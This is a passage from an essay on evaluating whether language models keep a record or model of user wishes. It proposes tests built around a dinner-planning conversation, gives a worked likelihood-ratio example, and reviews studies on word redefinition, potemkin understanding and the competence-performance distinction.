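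Their account could be extended to users, because what a user wants is also a fact about the world, though it can change from one message to the next. A model that recorded the user's wishes and used the record would have state-of-the-world understanding of the user. The record would have to be richer than a map of 64 squares, because it would need to distinguish a firm $60 limit from a passing thought about going vegetarian. The model would also have to revise it when a remark about the butcher made a different interpretation more likely.

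## Tests that could tell the two readings apart

The claim that a model keeps a record of the user's wishes, and revises it after a remark about the butcher, is specific enough for an experiment to refute. The two broad readings are much harder to test because a sceptic can put almost any success down to a familiar pattern, and a defender can put almost any failure down to unreliable interpretation. Four narrower hypotheses make firmer predictions:

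1. The model copies whatever the context mentioned last.
2. It follows a learned rule that cue words such as "never mind" set off.
3. It keeps a record of which requirements are in effect.
4. It has a model of what this user wants and why, and works out the requirements from that.

The table applies them to five kinds of test, using the dinner conversation.

| Test | Copying | Cue-word rule | Record | Model of the user |
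|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Withdrawn proposal:** after the vegetarian idea, the user mentions that the butcher has delivered | Keeps the meatless menu | Keeps it, because there is no cue word | Restores the meat | Restores the meat and asks what the butcher brought |
| **Redefined word:** "Sunday dinner" now means any meal that leaves enough for lunch | Uses whichever meaning came last | Uses the new meaning until any "never mind" | Uses the new meaning until the user drops it | The same, but reads a cousin's message in the ordinary sense |
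| **Unstated consequences:** the grandmother is on a low-salt diet | Adds the words "low-salt" to the old menu | Leaves the menu alone | Replaces the salty dishes | Replaces them and asks whether she eats alone |
| **Correction with a good or a bad reason:** the user says the soup is low in salt, citing either the label or its colour | Accepts both | Accepts both if they begin with "actually" | No firm prediction, since a record of wishes does not settle facts | Accepts the label and questions the colour, because the user wants a safe meal |
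| **Style to avoid:** the user writes in slang, but the grandmother will read the recipes | Writes them in slang | Changes style only at a word such as "formal" | No prediction unless the user has asked for a style | Writes them in plain sentences |

The last two tests are the most useful for distinguishing a record from a model of the user. A single language model could also fit different columns in different conversations. The Intent-Eval results make pure copying unlikely as a general explanation, but they cannot rule out a cue-word rule. Some models in Camassa and Shiller's experiments came close to pure copying.

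A fuller test of how models handle corrections could build on an experiment by Ma and colleagues. They gave models the same evidence either as a reference note or as the user's own claim, beginning "I think". Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of wrong answers when given the note, but only 40.0% when given the user's claim. It may be sensible to trust users somewhat less than reference works, which are more reliable, but here both versions contained the same evidence.

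### A worked example

Suppose a researcher writes 50 conversations in which the user redefines a familiar expression and later withdraws the definition. In one, the user gives "Sunday dinner" the private meaning from the table, then says, "Never mind that definition." The user next pastes in an old note that uses the phrase in either the withdrawn sense or the ordinary one, chosen by coin toss. Finally, the user asks the model to move Sunday dinner to six o'clock. The model succeeds if it changes only the meal on Sunday.

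A model that copied the latest meaning would succeed 50% of the time, because the coin decides which meaning came last. Suppose that a model that tracked the definition would succeed 90% of the time, allowing for some slips, and that the model under test succeeds in 41 of the 50 conversations. If a hypothesis gives each conversation a probability *p* of success, the probability of a particular series of 41 successes and 9 failures is *p*⁴¹(1 − *p*)⁹. The likelihood ratio compares the two hypotheses:

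(0.9⁴¹ × 0.1⁹) ÷ (0.5⁴¹ × 0.5⁹) = 1.8⁴¹ × 0.2⁹ ≈ 15,000.

Each success multiplies the odds in favour of tracking by 1.8, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2. Someone who began by thinking copying was 100 times as likely as tracking should now think tracking is about 150 times as likely as copying.

The ratio compares only the hypotheses that the researcher included. A model that tracked the definition in three quarters of conversations and copied in the rest would succeed 80% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5), and this mixture fits the result about four times as well as pure tracking. The coin tosses provide another check. If all nine failures came after a note with the withdrawn meaning, that would suggest some copying, because pure tracking would produce this pattern only about once in 500 times.

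A more serious problem is that the cue-word rule also predicts 90%. Every user in the test said "never mind", so the result is equally likely whether the model tracks the definition or follows the rule. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, and 5,000 more conversations of the same kind would not change it. The researcher has to rerun the test with users who withdraw the definition without using a cue word, and should add conversations where a cue word appears but the definition still stands.

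| What the user says after defining "Sunday dinner" | Correct meaning | Cue-word rule | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never mind that definition." | Ordinary | Right | Right |
| "My brother will be using this plan from now on, and he doesn't know our private vocabulary." | Ordinary | Wrong | Right |
| "Never mind the lentils." | New | Wrong | Right |
| "Can you add some lentils?" | New | Right | Right |

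If the test has equal numbers of each kind of conversation, the rule gets only about half of them right. A wider rule might treat any mention of a new reader as a cue, and the researcher would then need to test another kind of withdrawal. These steps could repeat many times, but a rule that handled every indirect withdrawal people could think of, and ignored every irrelevant "never mind", would do most of what a record does.

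The brother's message can also help distinguish a record from a model of the user. If the user later says the brother has gone home, the reason for dropping the private vocabulary no longer applies. A simple record would still list the definition as withdrawn, but a model that includes the user's reasons would make it sensible to ask whether the old meaning is back.

### The nearest published experiment

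In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) redefined a word for Qwen2.5-14B, then gave it a sentence to complete that did not mention the redefinition. For example, they told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and had it complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words, such instructions raised the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

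The table shows what one further sentence did. In the last two rows, the sentence to complete is about mailing a letter.

| Instruction | Next sentence | Word the model then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| "Letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter", as before |
| "Letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse" instead of "letter" |
| "Mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | "Letter" instead of "mouse" |
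| "Mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "Mouse", but less strongly |

Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model combined the instruction with the evidence from later usage. That would resemble a hearer who notices that a speaker has slipped back into the old meaning. However, in every row the model preferred the word in the latest sentence, as the copying hypothesis predicts. Only the weaker preference in the last row is evidence against copying, and it was not robust, since the probability of the recent word rose slightly when the instruction applied "for the rest of this conversation".

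Simple copying does not fully explain the result either, because the same sentences had little effect when no instruction came before them. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model changed its interpretation or was primed by the recent word. They also measured which word the model would write, although the instruction was about how to interpret a word. Asking the model which meals in the plan are Sunday dinners would test its interpretation more directly, and the correct answer would not be either of the competing words.

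### Controls

Another weakness of the worked example is that a model that ignored the new definition from the start would succeed nearly every time, because the ordinary meaning is correct after the withdrawal. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic problems with redefined symbols. One problem defines *AB*, which normally means "*A* and *B*", as "*A* or *B*", and asks for a simpler form of "*AB* or *A*′*B*", where *A*′ means "not *A*". Under the new definition the expression is always true, but ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro used the ordinary meaning and answered *B*. The models got five or six of the seven problems of this kind right. A researcher should therefore stop a copy of each conversation before the withdrawal and check that the model is using the new meaning.

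The material also has to be new to the model. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models solved familiar puzzles but rarely adjusted their reasoning when a small change altered the problem. A well-known example such as Humpty Dumpty's "glory" would therefore be a poor choice. Once researchers publish their test conversations, later models may also train on them.

Rewordings show whether a result depends on one particular phrase, but they add less evidence than new conversations do. Suppose the 50 trials were five conversations, each worded ten ways, and the wording never changed the result. The researcher would have only five independent results. Four successes out of five would favour tracking over copying by about 2 to 1, instead of 15,000 to 1.

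The test also needs a single-turn control, with the definition, its withdrawal and the request in one message. A second control should leave out the definition, to check that the model can move a meal to six o'clock without changing the others.

Human participants are necessary because nobody knows in advance how well a good interpreter would do. If only 70% of people return to the ordinary meaning after the remark about the brother, we can't say that tracking predicts 90%. The people and the model also need comparable preparation. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people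 or better, even on harder sentences.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is a capacity, from performance, which is behaviour on a given occasion. A student who knows a subject may fail the exam from nerves, and another may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily use this distinction to doubt that a model's success shows competence, but seldom to doubt that its failure shows a lack of competence.

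A test can hide an ability by requiring a second one. Researchers can ask a model which of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" is better English, or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. The probabilities often show a better grasp of grammar, because the direct question also requires the model to make judgments about sentences. Similarly, a model might follow the right dietary requirements but do badly when asked to list them.

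A test may also underestimate a model by limiting the length of its replies. *Room to Reconsider* reports that, after a user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when replies were limited to 96 tokens, and 43.2% on the same questions when the limit was 1,024.

Another mechanism in the model can interfere. For example, a small network that has learned the general method for adding on a clock may still give wrong answers until further training removes the sums it memorized earlier.

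This distinction could be used to excuse any failure. To support the claim that a model has a hidden ability, researchers need to find some condition in which it succeeds, such as a longer reply, a different question format or a few examples. If the model keeps failing under all of them, the simpler conclusion is that it lacks the ability. The difference may not matter much to someone with ham soup on the shopping list, who depends on how the model behaves in an ordinary chat.

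Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing an ability only because a model exercises it differently from people. A model's record of a user's wishes would have to work in new conversations, but it could do so without resembling human memory.

### Potemkin understanding

Passing a test can also be misleading, especially when the test was designed for people. Someone who can correctly explain what a haiku is can usually recognize one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such tests work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every example, so a few questions are enough to expose it.

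They make the argument precisely by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions *S* such that, for any interpretation a person might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, but then fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it says that the word doesn't rhyme.

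To measure how common this is, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also classify examples, write an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
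|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification rate so that guessing between yes and no scores 1. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

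The post's stronger objections are that students often memorize definitions they cannot apply, and that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues answer the worry that their tasks were too hard only with selected examples of mistakes they think no person would make. Some tasks do look hard. One asked for a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose between two actions with given probabilities, and many people who can define that kind of strategy would struggle to construct such a game. Failure rates also varied greatly by subject. When writing examples, GPT-4o failed 78% of the time in game theory and 18% in psychology.

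In a separate test, models judged whether their own examples fitted the concept. Inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, where 1 is no better than guessing. This result depends less on a comparison with people, because a model that rejects its own example has made a mistake either in producing the example or in judging it. But the mistake could be a slip, which would not show that the model has a strange concept of rhyme. All of these models are now old.

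People can be inconsistent in similar ways. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an experiment in which people could state the rule for even numbers but often mistook 798 for an odd one. In their own study, 142 people and 46 models answered questions about everyday causes. Most people knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on. When the soup was on the table instead, many people and models failed to choose "colder". People answered 71% of all questions correctly. A second group, given the same questions twice, tended to repeat its errors, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

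The accuracy of one small model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with people's at 0.89 across question types. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90% and 87%, but their answers resembled people's less. Tests designed for people may therefore become less suitable as models improve, because the remaining errors are less like ours. Studdiford and Lupyan also conclude that people rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If they are right, showing that a model matches patterns does not by itself show that it fails to understand.

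The central argument of Mancoridis and colleagues survives these criticisms because it does not depend on the rates they reported. A test made for people supports the same conclusion about a model only if the model makes errors like those people make. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, calls the general requirement measurement invariance, meaning that a test has to measure the same thing in both groups before anyone can compare their scores. In the dinner conversation, a person who moves only Sunday's meal to six o'clock has almost certainly dropped the private definition. A model might move the right meal and then count Wednesday's stew as a Sunday dinner in the next message, so the researcher has to ask it several different questions.

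### A scale of understanding

Reid and Vempala (2025), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, offer a way to choose such questions. They define five levels of understanding an algorithm, such as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers:

1. Carry it out on simple cases.
2. Show each step.
3. Write general instructions or code for it.
4. Explain why it works, or find an example with a given property.
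5. Work out what would happen if the algorithm or its input were different.

A fixed script could reach the first three levels, so the last two are more informative. For the dinner plan, the equivalent of level 5 would be asking which dishes could come back if the grandmother's doctor lifted the salt restriction. A model that had only swapped in a standard low-salt menu would have trouble answering.

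Reid and Vempala tested their scale on students and on three older versions of GPT. Of 34 students, they analysed the 23 who said they understood the algorithm and answered at least half of the questions. The students' scores fell steadily from level 1 to level 5, and doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the last two levels, which suggests that the scale measures something real in people. The models' scores did not follow the same order, since the models were better at writing code than at working through a case. A high score at level 3 is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student, much as Mancoridis and colleagues would predict.

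The students and the GPT models also made different kinds of errors. One question asked for a network in which an algorithm would find exactly six routes for extra flow. Six of nine students drew six parallel paths, and the other three did not try. None of the GPT models' networks needed six routes, and they showed no clear pattern. GPT-4 also kept trying to disprove a true statement about divisors until its reply turned into nonsense, which no student did. Yet its overall scores were close to those of doctoral students. Reid and Vempala decline to conclude that GPT-4 understood the algorithms better than the undergraduates it outscored, partly because their sample was small and the students may have been tired.

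### What no behavioural test could settle

A model could give the right replies in any finite set of conversations by following a rule that fails in the next one. Block's machine is the extreme case. Interventions on a model's internal activity can help by showing whether a record produced the replies. This matters most to people who want to rely on a model in untested situations, such as a dietitian whose patient has an unusual combination of illnesses.

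Whether a perfect score would count as understanding depends on how understanding is defined. Keller and Eisenmann note that satisfactory behaviour can be enough on accounts that define it as an ability. For Searle, no score would be enough. Lin proposes asking which tasks a model can reliably perform and what kinds of agency people are attributing to it, instead of whether it has a mind. An answer to the first question can be enough for someone who only wants seven safe dinners.

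Such tests also cannot show whether a model has experiences. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that this should not count against a machine that behaves exactly like a person, because we judge other people conscious from their behaviour too. But we also know that other people have brains like ours, so it is not obviously inconsistent to be less sure about the machine. The question matters to anyone deciding whether a model could be harmed, and it may matter to a user whose grandmother has just died and who wants to talk to someone who knows what that is like.
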